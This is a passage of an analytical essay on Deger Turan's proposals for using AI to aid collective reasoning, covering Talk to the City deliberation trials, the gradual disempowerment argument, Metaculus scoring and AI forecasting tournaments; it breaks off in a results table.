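# Deger Turan on using AI to improve collective reasoning

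## Turan's argument for shared world models over consensus

Deger Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events into forecasts. Before taking that job in 2024, Turan led the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit laboratory concerned with how AI systems fit into the societies that use them. Both jobs are in AI for epistemics, the use of AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs and reason well. Turan thinks AI should help people reason together and coordinate rather than reason for them.

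Turan states that position most fully in *Scaling Superforecasting*, an August 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Turan leaves several steps of the argument implicit there.

### From public comments to forecasts

Turan came to the subject through a thesis written around 2016 at Stanford, working with the linguist Dan Jurafsky. It examined the public's comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. By Turan's count there were 2 million comments. Many were form letters, and it was not obvious how an agency should weigh them, because a person who submits a campaign's letter may sincerely agree with it, but the same letter could also come from a bot. Turan recalls that even simple techniques for grouping similar texts helped a good deal, because officials had so little idea of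 what the comments said.

The thesis also left Turan wary of narrow measures. Once an agency uses a number to prove that it has listened to the public, the number is no longer a good sign of listening. Surveys have a related fault. People asked to choose between a road from A to B and one from A to C can't answer that the town needs a bridge.

Turan then founded Cerebra Technologies (the interview's transcript wrongly calls it "Cortico"). The company forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand across 300 million people for governments, hedge funds and retailers, according to a short biography, the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*. He next took over the AI Objectives Institute after its founder, the internet security pioneer Peter Eckersley, died unexpectedly. Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* gives his title as first president and CEO. The institute set out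 to apply existing models to social problems and ruled out building more powerful ones. Turan's longest project there was Talk to the City, a deliberation tool that collects and organises many people's views on a shared question.

Talk to the City could show a government what people wanted, but not whether a given policy would achieve it. Turan gives this gap as the reason for moving to Metaculus. Turan calls what people want "desirability" rather than "preference" because wants change, can be circular, and may be unclear to the people who hold them.

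### Coordination and the three inputs

Turan's argument begins with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which Turan calls "failure to coordinate in the face of risk". This is too strong as a definition, since a disaster that nobody saw coming is not a failure to coordinate. Turan's narrower explanation, that people who see a danger and still do not act together lack the capacity to coordinate, is easier to defend. The favourite example of successful coordination is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it. Turan made a similar case for forecasting, as a way to help humanity coordinate on existential risks, on another podcast, Consistently Candid, in the episode *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*.

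Turan argues that coordination needs a shared world model. A world model is a picture of which causes lead to which outcomes, and a person, a group or a machine can hold one. People who share a world model can still reach different conclusions. Turan wants models "that can contain the disagreements", so that people agree on how the parts of a question fit together and can identify where their estimates diverge. Groups get there through collective sensemaking, the process of working out what is happening, why, and what might follow. Turan calls the larger goal epistemic security, a society's ability to form reliable beliefs about the future that people can inspect and challenge. An accurate machine oracle that nobody can check would not meet this definition.

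Turan's interest in world models predates his work at Metaculus. In *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, a plan written for the AI Objectives Institute, Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed working towards a comprehensive formal model of the world as a basis for AI alignment, starting with small tools that institutions could use for ordinary decisions. In 2024 Turan still hoped that language models would help write such models, which he valued mainly because people could inspect them and correct their errors.

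A decision then needs three inputs:

- desirabilities, from the people whom the decision affects;
- possible actions, from policymakers;
- likely outcomes of each action, from domain experts.

Turan calls this a division of labour and wants continual exchange among the three, which matters as much as the division itself. A forecast may change what people want by showing them what it would cost or how little it would achieve, and the public may notice that a bridge is missing from the list of actions. Elections do poorly by this standard because voters give only one coarse signal of what they want, about a list of options that somebody else wrote. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024), published two months before the interview, drew much the same division for decisions about allocating resources, with experts forecasting the consequences of each option and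 the general public judging desirability. It ends with the hope that AI will "augment rather than automate" policymaking.

Metaculus contributes to the experts' share of the work. This work naturally takes the form of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action. If the forecasts for two actions differ widely, the choice between them matters, and a policymaker can use the forecasts to make it.

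Turan's commitment continued through 2026. In May, *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026) presented forecasting as "epistemic infrastructure" for governments that must revise their beliefs quickly, a phrase already in Metaculus's mission statement. In November, the MATS research fellowship's mentor page, *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, included coordination mechanisms and collective intelligence among Turan's interests and still listed Turan as president of the AI Objectives Institute.

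### The consensus illusion

The obvious alternative to this scheme is to look for whatever everyone can agree on. Turan thinks this approach fails in a predictable way, because people mistake a statement everyone can accept for a good policy, and calls this mistake the consensus illusion.

The example comes from a civic data set in which residents appeared to agree that their community should build more bike lanes. Turan asks whether one should therefore go on a particular street. The answer is no, because nobody agreed to that and nobody wants any particular street made narrower. The residents did agree with the general statement, but it won their support by leaving out where the lanes would go.

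Turan argues that consensus brings power in the present system. Views with broad support get a hearing, so people who want to be heard have a reason to state their views less accurately and more vaguely, until enough others can endorse them. Politicians have always done this. The worry about AI is that a language model trained to find statements people can agree on will do it faster and more fluently, and that the result will look like the will of the people.

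Turan had a mixed view of a 2022 DeepMind paper about fine-tuning language models (training them further for a narrower task) to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. Turan called the paper great, and some of its techniques were used in Talk to the City. But Turan objected to its goal, saying that finding agreement does not mean finding good policy and that the two quite often differ. This seems right, though it is an objection to only one use of the technique. A statement that most of a group endorses is a good place to start a discussion, and the problem arises only when an official treats that statement as settling the matter.

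Turan would instead have the model find the views that clash, represent each faithfully, and identify the cruxes between them. A crux is a factual belief that, if it changed, would change someone's view of a policy. The best case is a double crux, where two people on opposite sides would each switch if they turned out to be wrong about the same fact. They then share a world model in the sense that matters but lack data, so they can commission research or ask forecasters.

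Turan contrasts this with what the interview calls a "risky alliance". Two people support policy A, one because they expect it to lead to B, the other because the alliance is useful for now, though they think B unlikely. They have agreed on an action without sharing a view of the world, and have put off their quarrel until A is in place. Turan thinks that a society that builds enough such alliances becomes polarised, and that people's opinions on unrelated questions become correlated because of who is allied with whom.

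The whole scheme can be applied to the bike lanes, although Turan does not do this in the interview. Residents would say what they want from the streets: safer cycling, room for deliveries, somewhere to park. City engineers would list specific routes and designs. Traffic experts and forecasters would estimate how each route would change injuries, journey times and shop takings. Some of the opposition would probably depend on a crux. For example, a shopkeeper who objects because customers will stop coming might drop the objection if takings were likely to hold up. The city council would be much better placed to pick a street, even though the process would not produce a slogan that everyone could sign.

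### Gradual disempowerment

Turan gives two reasons for using AI to improve collective reasoning: it could help people coordinate, and people may lose influence if AI simply takes over their work and thinking. He and five others wrote the best-known account of that danger, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The six make its claims jointly, and the paper does not indicate which are Turan's.

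Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought step by step. 80,000 Hours points out in *Gradual disempowerment* that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming against people.

People keep large institutions more or less on their side through two kinds of control. Explicit controls include voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit controls exist because institutions need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so there is a limit to how badly it can treat them. When AI can do the work instead, the implicit controls weaken first. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are content. Citizens may keep the vote, but they have less leverage to back it up. The effects also spread between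 domains. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gain on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would protect human influence.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is in tension with the view that coordination fails mostly because people lack a shared picture. They argue that people might not notice what was happening and join together to stop it. A firm or government that holds back alone loses ground to those that do not, even if everyone sees clearly where things are heading. Meanwhile, the process erodes people's ability to act together. On this account, a shared world model seems necessary but far from sufficient.

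The paper discusses remedies that include both halves of Turan's programme. It describes rules requiring human oversight as stopgaps, because competition penalises organisations that keep slow and expensive human checks. To strengthen human influence, it suggests investing in forecasting, tools for bargaining and cooperation, and better democratic processes, though it expresses doubt that more direct democracy would be enough. These are directions for research, and the paper offers no evidence that forecasting or deliberation tools would be strong enough to offset the economic pressure it describes.

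The account is an argument from incentives, not a measurement, and the conference version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025), is labelled a position paper. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), observes that this and similar scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI while human influence declines. That assumption needs defending, because societies whose institutions are failing may not keep building chip factories and data centres on schedule. But the incentive argument does not require perfectly smooth progress, only that AI at some point becomes a cheaper substitute for most human work and that nobody replaces the leverage people lose.

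This is a problem for the three-input scheme, in which the public's role is to say what it wants. An institution that no longer depends on the public can record those wishes accurately and then ignore them.

### Where shared facts run out

Even if the scheme works as intended and everyone accepts the same forecasts, people will still disagree about plenty, and one of Turan's own examples shows why. Turan recalled a study, without remembering its source, that asked people how many mistaken admissions they would accept to avoid turning away one immigrant who deserved to enter. Some self-described liberals said five and others said 300. Turan used this to show how widely views can differ among people who share the label "liberal".

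Two people can agree on the facts about an applicant and still disagree about whether to admit them. Let *r* be the number of mistaken admissions that someone would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, and *p* the probability that the applicant deserves entry. Refusing has an expected loss of *r* × *p*, and admitting has one of 1 − *p*, so the person should admit whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). That threshold is one in six, or about 17%, for the person who said five, and about 0.3% for the person who said 300. If an applicant has a 10% chance of deserving entry, the first person refuses and the second admits. Their disagreement has no crux in Turan's sense, because it comes from how bad they think each kind of mistake is.

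Conflicts of interest are harder still, since the parties may agree on the facts and even on the values. The shopkeeper and the cyclist can accept the same forecast of lost parking and prevented injuries, but the shopkeeper still loses the parking. Turan's ozone example is less helpful here than it looks, because governments' agreement about what the chemicals were doing opened the negotiation, but finishing it took threats and money. The treaty that phased out the chemicals also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and later paid poorer members to switch.

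Other writers treat this as a separate task that needs its own tools. A March 2025 piece by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, names epistemic tools, which improve judgement, and coordination tools as distinct needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise names bargaining tools alongside forecasting. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* discusses a proposal by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind for "Coasean bargaining at scale", in which AI would make it easy for people helped by a decision to strike a deal with those harmed by it. The post supports removing friction from such bargains, but objects to waiting for more advanced AI before starting and to assuming that everyone will need a personal AI delegate.

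Turan recognises these problems, and asks in the interview whether people can find positive-sum games and who will bear the burdens that fall on others. The scheme helps with those questions by separating what people want from what they expect to happen, so that people can no longer present a disagreement about values as one about facts. Its forecasts can also show who would lose and roughly how much, which is where any fair compensation has to start. But it has no rule for deciding when desirabilities conflict, so somebody still has to vote, bargain or rule on the matter. It also leaves open who chooses the outcomes that the experts will forecast, and that choice depends partly on values too. If the city asks only about injuries and journey times, for example, the forecasts will leave out what matters to people who care about parking.

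Compromise may also be more valuable than Turan allows. A weaker policy that all sides can live with may work better than a stronger one that half of them will sabotage, and in a war the agreement itself is most of what people want. Turan and McKenzie describe an example from 2020, when a UN adviser used Remesh, an online platform for consulting large groups, to learn what the Libyan public and leaders on both sides of the country's conflict needed. They credit the insights from that consultation with a ceasefire within a week of deliberation. Ceasefires have many causes, so the platform's contribution is hard to judge, but the agreement was real.

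The same paper describes a decision process for the Mina Foundation, a blockchain organisation, that comes close to requiring consensus. The process accepts a proposal if nearly everyone votes yes and rejects it if nearly everyone votes no. A mixed vote sends the proposal back for one revision and a second vote, and it fails if it falls short again. This rule protects minorities but also favours the status quo. Turan's warning applies here because the surest way to pass a proposal is to make it vague. The case against consensus is therefore best read as a case against using agreement to measure quality. Agreement can still be useful as a condition of peace or legitimacy.

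Turan and McKenzie also found that groups with a shared goal made much faster progress with these tools than groups without one. They considered labour unions a promising next case. A union's members already want many of the same things, so more of their disagreements are about what would work.

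## Gathering what people want with language models

The first of Turan's three inputs, what people want, is hard to collect well. A poll can reach thousands of people, but its questions are narrow and often leading. A focus group lets people explain themselves, but has room for only a few. Turan and McKenzie attribute this trade-off to the limited amount human analysts can read. New York's incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ran into a similar limit in December 2025. Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice* reports that he spent 12 hours listening to 142 residents, an average of about five minutes each.

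Turan and McKenzie propose that everyone answer an open question at whatever length they like, and that a language model read the answers. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from a three-way tension between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. A model that reads 10,000 answers helps with participation, but the 10,000 people still haven't talked to each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls AI a "partial but meaningful solution" to the conflict between scale and depth.

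### Clusters of people and clusters of ideas

Turan says Polis, an open-source polling tool, has influenced these ideas more than any other platform. Participants in a Polis consultation see short statements, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each, and can add statements of their own. The software puts the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement, compresses the grid to a few dimensions, and groups people who voted alike. It does not analyse the text of the statements. The Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used Polis in the mid-2010s to find common ground on ride-sharing rules among groups that included taxi drivers and Uber users.

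Turan complains that Polis lets people write only "tweet-sized things". Talk to the City accepts long free text, transcripts of audio and video, and Polis data. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that Polis produces clusters of people, while Talk to the City produces clusters of ideas. Polis can show that an idea has support across hostile groups, but only if someone has put it in a short statement. Talk to the City can bring out an idea that nobody thought to put to a vote, but the number of people who mention an idea is not the number who agree with it, since someone who never brought up housing, for example, may still care about it.

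The version that Turan and McKenzie describe works in four steps:

1. A language model reads all the responses and writes a two-level list of topics and subtopics.
2. It goes through each response again, extracts the key claims, and files each one under a subtopic with the passage it came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping all the source passages.
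4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and builds an interactive report, where a reader can move from a topic to a claim to the words behind it.

The 2023 version extracted the arguments first, grouped them with clustering algorithms, and then had a model name the groups. Writing the topics first probably makes the report easier to follow, but an idea missing from the list in step one then has no obvious place in step two.

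The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) says the tool usually costs under $10 to run on about 100 paragraph-long responses. It also says the tool looks for disagreements between groups of respondents and suggests possible cruxes. Turan's argument depends on this function more than any other, but the checks reported from the trials covered claims and topics, not cruxes.

### The trials of 2023 and 2024

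The trials used GPT-4 and other models of its time, so their results are now history.

The Recursive Public pilot used both tools. The think tank Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used a grant from OpenAI to recruit 528 people internationally, 327 young people from around the world, and 212 people in Taiwan to discuss how to govern AI. The international group was asked about broad priorities and reached at least 70% agreement on 307 of 389 statements. The other two groups discussed a harder question, whether AI should answer differently in different cultures on subjects such as women's rights. The young people reached that level of agreement on 2 of 51 statements and the Taiwanese group on 43 of 75. The lower agreement on the harder question fits Turan's account of the consensus illusion, though the comparison is loose because different people answered the two questions.

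The team then filtered the statements about broad priorities before mapping them with Talk to the City. They kept only statements with more than five votes on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the number from 389 to 250. That made sense for a list of shared priorities, but it discarded the most contested statements, which Turan would most want to see. The tool's labels were also weak, with two clusters named "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". Human analysts worked out that one was about AI's own environmental costs and the other about using AI to protect the environment.

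The team also had Anthropic's Claude summarise the young people's discussion, and found "strong alignment" with the human summaries. The themes may well match, but the vote totals are inconsistent. Claude's summary divides 54 statements among three themes and reports no more than 104 "disagree" votes for any theme, yet one statement quoted in the same summary drew 207 by itself. The theme totals therefore cannot be counts of votes, although readers would take them for that.

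The tool's largest body of text came from Taiwan's AI Assembly in late 2023. More than 400 people attended five workshops and gave over 2,000 opinions, which the organisers transcribed. The report covered the five set subjects, such as medical data and education, and also identified themes that ran across the workshops, including one labelled "Society and Culture". Turan and McKenzie guessed that a human author would have kept largely to the set subjects. Several experienced users said the report conveyed context and nuance better than earlier tools, but their interviewers were staff from the institute and Taiwan's digital ministry, who had a stake in the answer.

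The Taiwan trial also showed that the model merged ideas that only partly overlapped when it had fewer topics to work with. One version combined a question about whether smart wheelchairs would save patients trips to hospital with a question about whether fewer people would accompany patients there. The team kept the long list of topics, although it made the report hard to skim.

Heal Michigan was much smaller and produced the best-known figure. In the summer of 2023, Silent Cry, a non-profit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families, worked with the institute to record video interviews with 12 people, ten of whom had been in prison. The model extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of recordings. The interviewees reviewed the claims and flagged 26 (4.91%). The team corrected 11 and removed the other 15 (2.84% of the total).

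The Mina Foundation trial was the least successful, mainly because people had little to say. The foundation asked its members for votes and reasons through a bot on the chat service Discord. Fewer than half responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason, so the report was sparse. Turan and McKenzie contrast this with Michigan, where people knew the report might affect policies that mattered to them. They suggest a model able to ask follow-up questions might have drawn out more, but a better model would not have fixed the problem.

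In the 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Turan described a union survey that comes closest to the process Turan wants. The union worked on veterans' health and had 20 days to agree on a policy and propose it to the government, which normally left members no time to deliberate. Its new president sent all members an open question, which they could answer in languages including Spanish and Tagalog. Turan recalled that "maybe 200" replies arrived in the first 24 hours. The tool sorted the replies into four viewpoints, and the union sent these back to members for comment. The cycle could then repeat.

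The second round mattered because it let people respond to views they had not considered, which an ordinary survey does not allow. The union had to organise that round itself. The institute's process card lists the lack of a feedback loop as a deliberate limitation. In an archived conversation in Taiwan, Turan said the tool "does one thing" and suggested running three surveys back to back, each informed by the last. His account of the union does not give the size of its membership or the effect on its policy, so it shows that the process can be fast but provides little evidence about whether it led to a better decision.

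### What the error rate leaves out

Turan and McKenzie rely on the Michigan figure when they say that models summarise long discussions with "reasonable accuracy". Of the 26 flagged claims, only seven were faulty summaries, or 1.3% of all claims. Four were in the wrong category, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that people wanted removed for other reasons. So the model misstated what people had said less often than the headline figure suggests. Across reports in general, however, up to 10% of the opinions extracted were redundant or in the wrong place, according to the process card.

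All of these figures measure whether the claims in a report are right. They can't measure how much of what people said is missing, because the interviewees reviewed only claims the model had already chosen. Turan and McKenzie give the example of a woman who left prison, did everything she was supposed to do, and still could not find housing. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually gave it to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotes supporting better access to housing.

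Turan and McKenzie regret the loss of a humanising detail, but the report arguably lost a policy idea too. Everyone can accept a statement like "There needs to be better access to housing". Her story suggests that a city could let people take over vacant houses and repair them, a specific idea equivalent to Turan's missing bridge.

Sorting topics by number of claims introduces another distortion because it favours people who talk more. Two of the 12 Michigan interviewees supplied 155 of the 529 claims, or 29%. Counting people would be fairer than counting claims, and according to the process card, reports show how many respondents discussed each topic.

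Turan and McKenzie also give conflicting views on whether the model is neutral. In the Mina case they call language models a "relatively objective" alternative to human analysts because a model gains nothing from the outcome of a vote. Earlier in the same paper they warn that safety training may skew how a model reports opinions that are offensive or widely considered immoral. This training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The warning is the stronger point, since a model with no stake in a decision can still produce a biased summary. The model can also err in the opposite direction, as in Michigan, where it used words such as "convict" that went against the community's norms. People still shape the result too, because whoever creates the report can edit the prompts, including the suggested themes, the number of clusters and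 how aggressively the model merges claims, and could use those settings to hide a complaint.

The paper proposes three safeguards against different errors. Links to the source let readers catch claims that distort what someone said, but they don't reveal what the summary omits. Asking participants to confirm the summary of their views can catch omissions if they are asked what was left out as well as whether the summary is right. Comparing the model's summary with one that people wrote separately can also catch omissions, and it doesn't depend on participants remembering what they said. The Michigan trial used the second safeguard, but mostly asked participants only whether the summary was right.

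### Later evidence on minority views

The largest later test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view, then rated a summary on criteria that included how well it represented that view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

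To study minority opinions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new responses on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart. When the researchers used software to pick out statistically unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, although the two methods identified mostly different people. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

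The finding is credible, but its exact size is less certain. The judge's scores correlated with people's own at only about 0.48, and its ranking of models was least reliable on representativeness, which the minority comparison depends on. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The same study found that scores rose until a model had about 100 opinions to summarise and then levelled off, which it treats as a failure to use more input. A more favourable interpretation is that summaries of 300 people's opinions represented them about as well as summaries of 100 people's did, since the judge compared each summary with the opinions that went into it. In any case, these models summarised all the opinions at once, whereas Talk to the City extracts claims from each response separately. That should protect unusual views during extraction, though they could still disappear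 when the model lists topics or merges similar claims.

Research on official meetings also found omissions. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to identify the issues in city council transcripts. The model was reliable on substantive issues and highly accurate on vote tallies. Its disagreements with the human coding came mainly from routine items, such as warrant approvals, which it tended to leave out or combine. This does little harm if the items really are routine, but the model's output determines which items are treated that way. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) offers a better test for such losses. It traces a summary's content back to individual speakers and measures separately whether each speaker appears and whether the summary attributes the right views to them. The first measure might have caught the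 missing house if it had been applied to Heal Michigan.

Multiple choice would still be worse, because it loses everything people would have added in their own words, while a summary that underweights those additions loses only some of them. In *In your own words* (2026), a study of survey questions about identity, 67% of respondents said that describing their race in free text added important information that the standard categories missed. Members of racial minorities wrote 15% more than others, and members of gender minorities wrote 72% more.

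Talk to the City has moved beyond its trials. In 2024 Turan said that several Japanese municipalities were using it through Liquitous, a Japanese company. By September 2025 the AI Objectives Institute offered it as an open-source hosted service that sorts claims into topics and subtopics, according to the institute's code page, *Talk to the City*. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed it alongside Polis as a tool for mass deliberation.

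### Who answers

Even a perfect summary would describe only the people who took part. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) notes that researchers have long documented that the people who comment to local government are unrepresentative. The process card lists a sufficiently representative sample among the tool's assumptions, so the organiser has to provide one. An open invitation can fall well short of this. In the Recursive Public pilot, international participants came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, about 65% were men, and about half worked in or around AI.

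Devine and colleagues defend this as a "voices in the room" approach, which aims to hear from every group with a stake, not to mirror the population. That works for finding out which arguments exist, because one articulate taxi driver can make the taxi drivers' case, but not for finding out how common a view is. Ranking topics by volume in a report still encourages readers to treat the ranking as a measure of public support. An agency that needs to know how many people want something should put the viewpoints from the open question to a random sample in an ordinary poll.

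## Estimating what a policy would do with human and AI forecasts

A poll might show that most people in San Francisco want less homelessness, but it wouldn't show how the city should spend its next $5 million. Turan gives this example in the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, asking whether the city should build two more houses or spend the money on lobbying. The gap between knowing what people want and knowing how to achieve it led Turan from deliberation tools to forecasting.

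### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus and give a probability for an event. The site combines everyone's latest answers into the community prediction. Metaculus says that for a yes/no question this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, although Turan called it a weighted mean in the interview. An extreme answer can shift a mean much more than a median. If five people say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 95%, the mean is 41% but the median is 30%. On numeric questions each forecaster submits a probability distribution, and the site averages the distributions.

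Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This score is ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance and reports some probability *r*. The expected score is 0.6 × ln(*r*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *r*):

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
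|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.693 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.673 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.778 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.229 |

The honest report of 60% gives the highest expected score, because the slope of that score, 0.6/*r* − 0.4/(1 − *r*), is positive below 60%, zero at 60% and negative above it. If the score were simply *p*, its expected value would be 0.4 + 0.2*r*, and the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

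Metaculus mostly shows people a Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

Turan contrasts this with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A trader who thinks the market's 60% is correct has no reason to trade, so nobody finds out that the trader agrees. On Metaculus the same person gains by entering 60%. Turan also objects that markets are zero-sum, but so are Metaculus's peer scores, which add up to zero on every question and are used to divide the prize money in tournaments. Someone who agrees with the crowd can still gain because the crowd's forecast beats most of the individuals in it.

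That also lets people do well without thinking. Turan concedes that someone who just copies the community prediction will "do pretty well in a tournament" while adding no independent information. If many people copy, the crowd's forecast mostly repeats a few people's judgement. Metaculus therefore hides the community prediction for the first part of many tournament questions, though people can still copy it later.

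### Why accurate forecasts go unused

Turan thought in 2024 that forecasts were already accurate enough to be worth using, yet few governments or companies relied on them, so Turan concluded that the bottleneck was usefulness rather than accuracy. One of the interview's best examples of a useful forecast comes from a Metaculus user in Ukraine, who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022 because of the site's estimates of how likely a Russian invasion was. The invasion began 11 days later. The user had one obvious choice to make, and it depended on the single event being forecast, which is rarely true of the decisions officials face.

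Turan proposed building "Minitaculuses", sites that each host a set of questions about a single goal, such as reducing homelessness in San Francisco. Each answer should inform the main question, so that organisers can see which facts would most change the decision and assign forecasters to them.

Turan wanted to cover vague subjects with indexes that combine perhaps 30 related forecasts, much as a stock index combines share prices. Metaculus's best-known questions about artificial general intelligence date from 2020, and one requires an AI to pass a Turing test with expert judges. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that an expert can spot a current chatbot because it knows too much, which developers could change if they cared to. An index can still be useful if one of its questions ages badly like this. But somebody has to choose the questions and their weights, and people who disagree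 about what matters will choose differently.

Forecasters also need to publish their reasoning. Turan gave an example, introduced as made up but based on a real conversation in Taiwan, in which the probability that China will disrupt the island's electricity grid rises from 30% to 40% without any comments. An official there told Turan that without knowing the reason, "I cannot take this into account". Metaculus pays its pro forecasters, who have strong records on the site, partly to write such explanations.

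### Conditional forecasts and causes

The most direct remedy is the conditional forecast. Metaculus builds it from a yes/no "parent" question and a "child" question that forecasters answer twice, once assuming the parent's answer is yes and once assuming it is no. The site used this format before Turan arrived, and its Conditional Cup, a tournament of such pairs, opened in October 2023.

In this invented example, a city council is considering a $5 million rent assistance programme. Forecasters give a 60% chance that homelessness will fall next year if the council funds the programme and a 30% chance if it doesn't. That difference looks like a strong case for funding it.

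Suppose that only the economy affects whether homelessness falls. The chance of a fall is 70% in a good year and 20% in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the council funds the programme in 80% of good years, when it has more tax revenue, and 20% of bad ones. If it funds the programme, the chance that homelessness falls is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. Forecasts of 60% and 30% would both be exactly right, even though the programme has no effect on homelessness.

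The scoring rule makes this worse because it rewards forecasters for treating the council's decision as a clue about the economy. A forecaster who saw that the programme was useless and answered 45% to both questions would give the council better advice but expect a lower score.

The council could remove the gap by asking for separate forecasts for good and bad years, but only if someone has thought to consider the economy. When nobody knows what else drives the decision, the forecasters' written reasoning may be the only way to tell whether they expect the policy to cause the result. Published reasoning therefore seems essential to conditional forecasts, though Turan presents it mainly as a way to make forecasts easier to act on.

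Turan also wants forecasts about options that nobody is likely to choose, such as San Francisco spending $70 million on public transport in a particular way. If the city never does it, the forecasts can't be scored. Turan accepts this and would tell pro forecasters that their answers will help someone allocate money. That may persuade them to try hard, but the main evidence of their accuracy would be their record on other questions, and someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting the effects of a bus lane.

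Turan suggests forecasting short-term proxies and whether each one is a good guide to the final goal, which would help a little. A better test would be to have forecasters predict the results of randomised policy trials before publication, because those trials measure a policy's effects. Until forecasters have a track record on such trials, it is too early to treat accuracy as solved and usefulness as the only remaining problem.

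### The AI tournament and the measles problem

All these remedies need far more forecasts than people have time to make. Turan called human attention the "real limitation", and AI forecasters are an obvious way around it. In the summer of 2024 Metaculus began its AI Forecasting Benchmark Series, a year of quarterly tournaments for bots with $120,000 in prizes. Each question stayed open for 24 hours. Entrants ran their own bots and could improve them at any time, but were not allowed to adjust one for a particular question. Metaculus enforced this rule through an honour system, helped by the large number of questions. Bots had to post their reasoning, but only their probabilities counted towards the score.

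The organisers also checked for coherence by including some questions that asked for the opposite of another question and others that split a number into ranges. Bots did badly on these. Turan's example about measles cases is garbled in the interview's transcript, but he probably meant that bots gave a 75% chance of more than 200 cases and a 70% chance of more than 300. That leaves 5% for the range between, but the bots gave 65% when asked about it directly. Their probabilities for the three possible ranges therefore added up to 160%. Averaging several bots did not help, because none of them had an underlying estimate of how many cases there would be.

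One simple fix is to have the bot identify that the questions are related, make one estimate, and answer all of them from it. A more ambitious fix is to have software calculate the answers from the kind of formal model that Turan hoped language models would help write. For measles, the formal model might be a probability distribution for the number of cases, built from assumptions about vaccination and travel. The 5% then follows by subtraction. For a budget, the language model would write down the options, the total available and the rule that spending can't exceed it, and an optimisation program would calculate how to divide the money.

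This would guarantee coherence but not accuracy, since a model with the wrong vaccination rate gives consistent but wrong answers. A doctor who knows the correct rate can find and fix the mistake in the model, but couldn't do so if given only a figure of 65%.

By 2026 the arithmetic had become less of a problem. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add to 100%. This is an impression rather than a test result, from someone who works with an AI forecasting company. The tournaments also now include numeric questions that require a whole distribution, which prevents the measles mistake within a single question.

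The bots may not have achieved these results by building the inspectable models Turan wanted. According to its maker, the spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches in parallel, asks language models for forecasts, and combines the results of multiple runs. It also constructs distributions for numeric questions, but these do not show which causes lead to which outcomes.

### Bots catch up with the pros

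Metaculus has since renamed the series FutureEval. To compare bots with people, it gives a team of ten pro forecasters some of the bots' questions and hides the pros' answers from the bots. It then picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines their forecasts. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the bots did worse than the pros.

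| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
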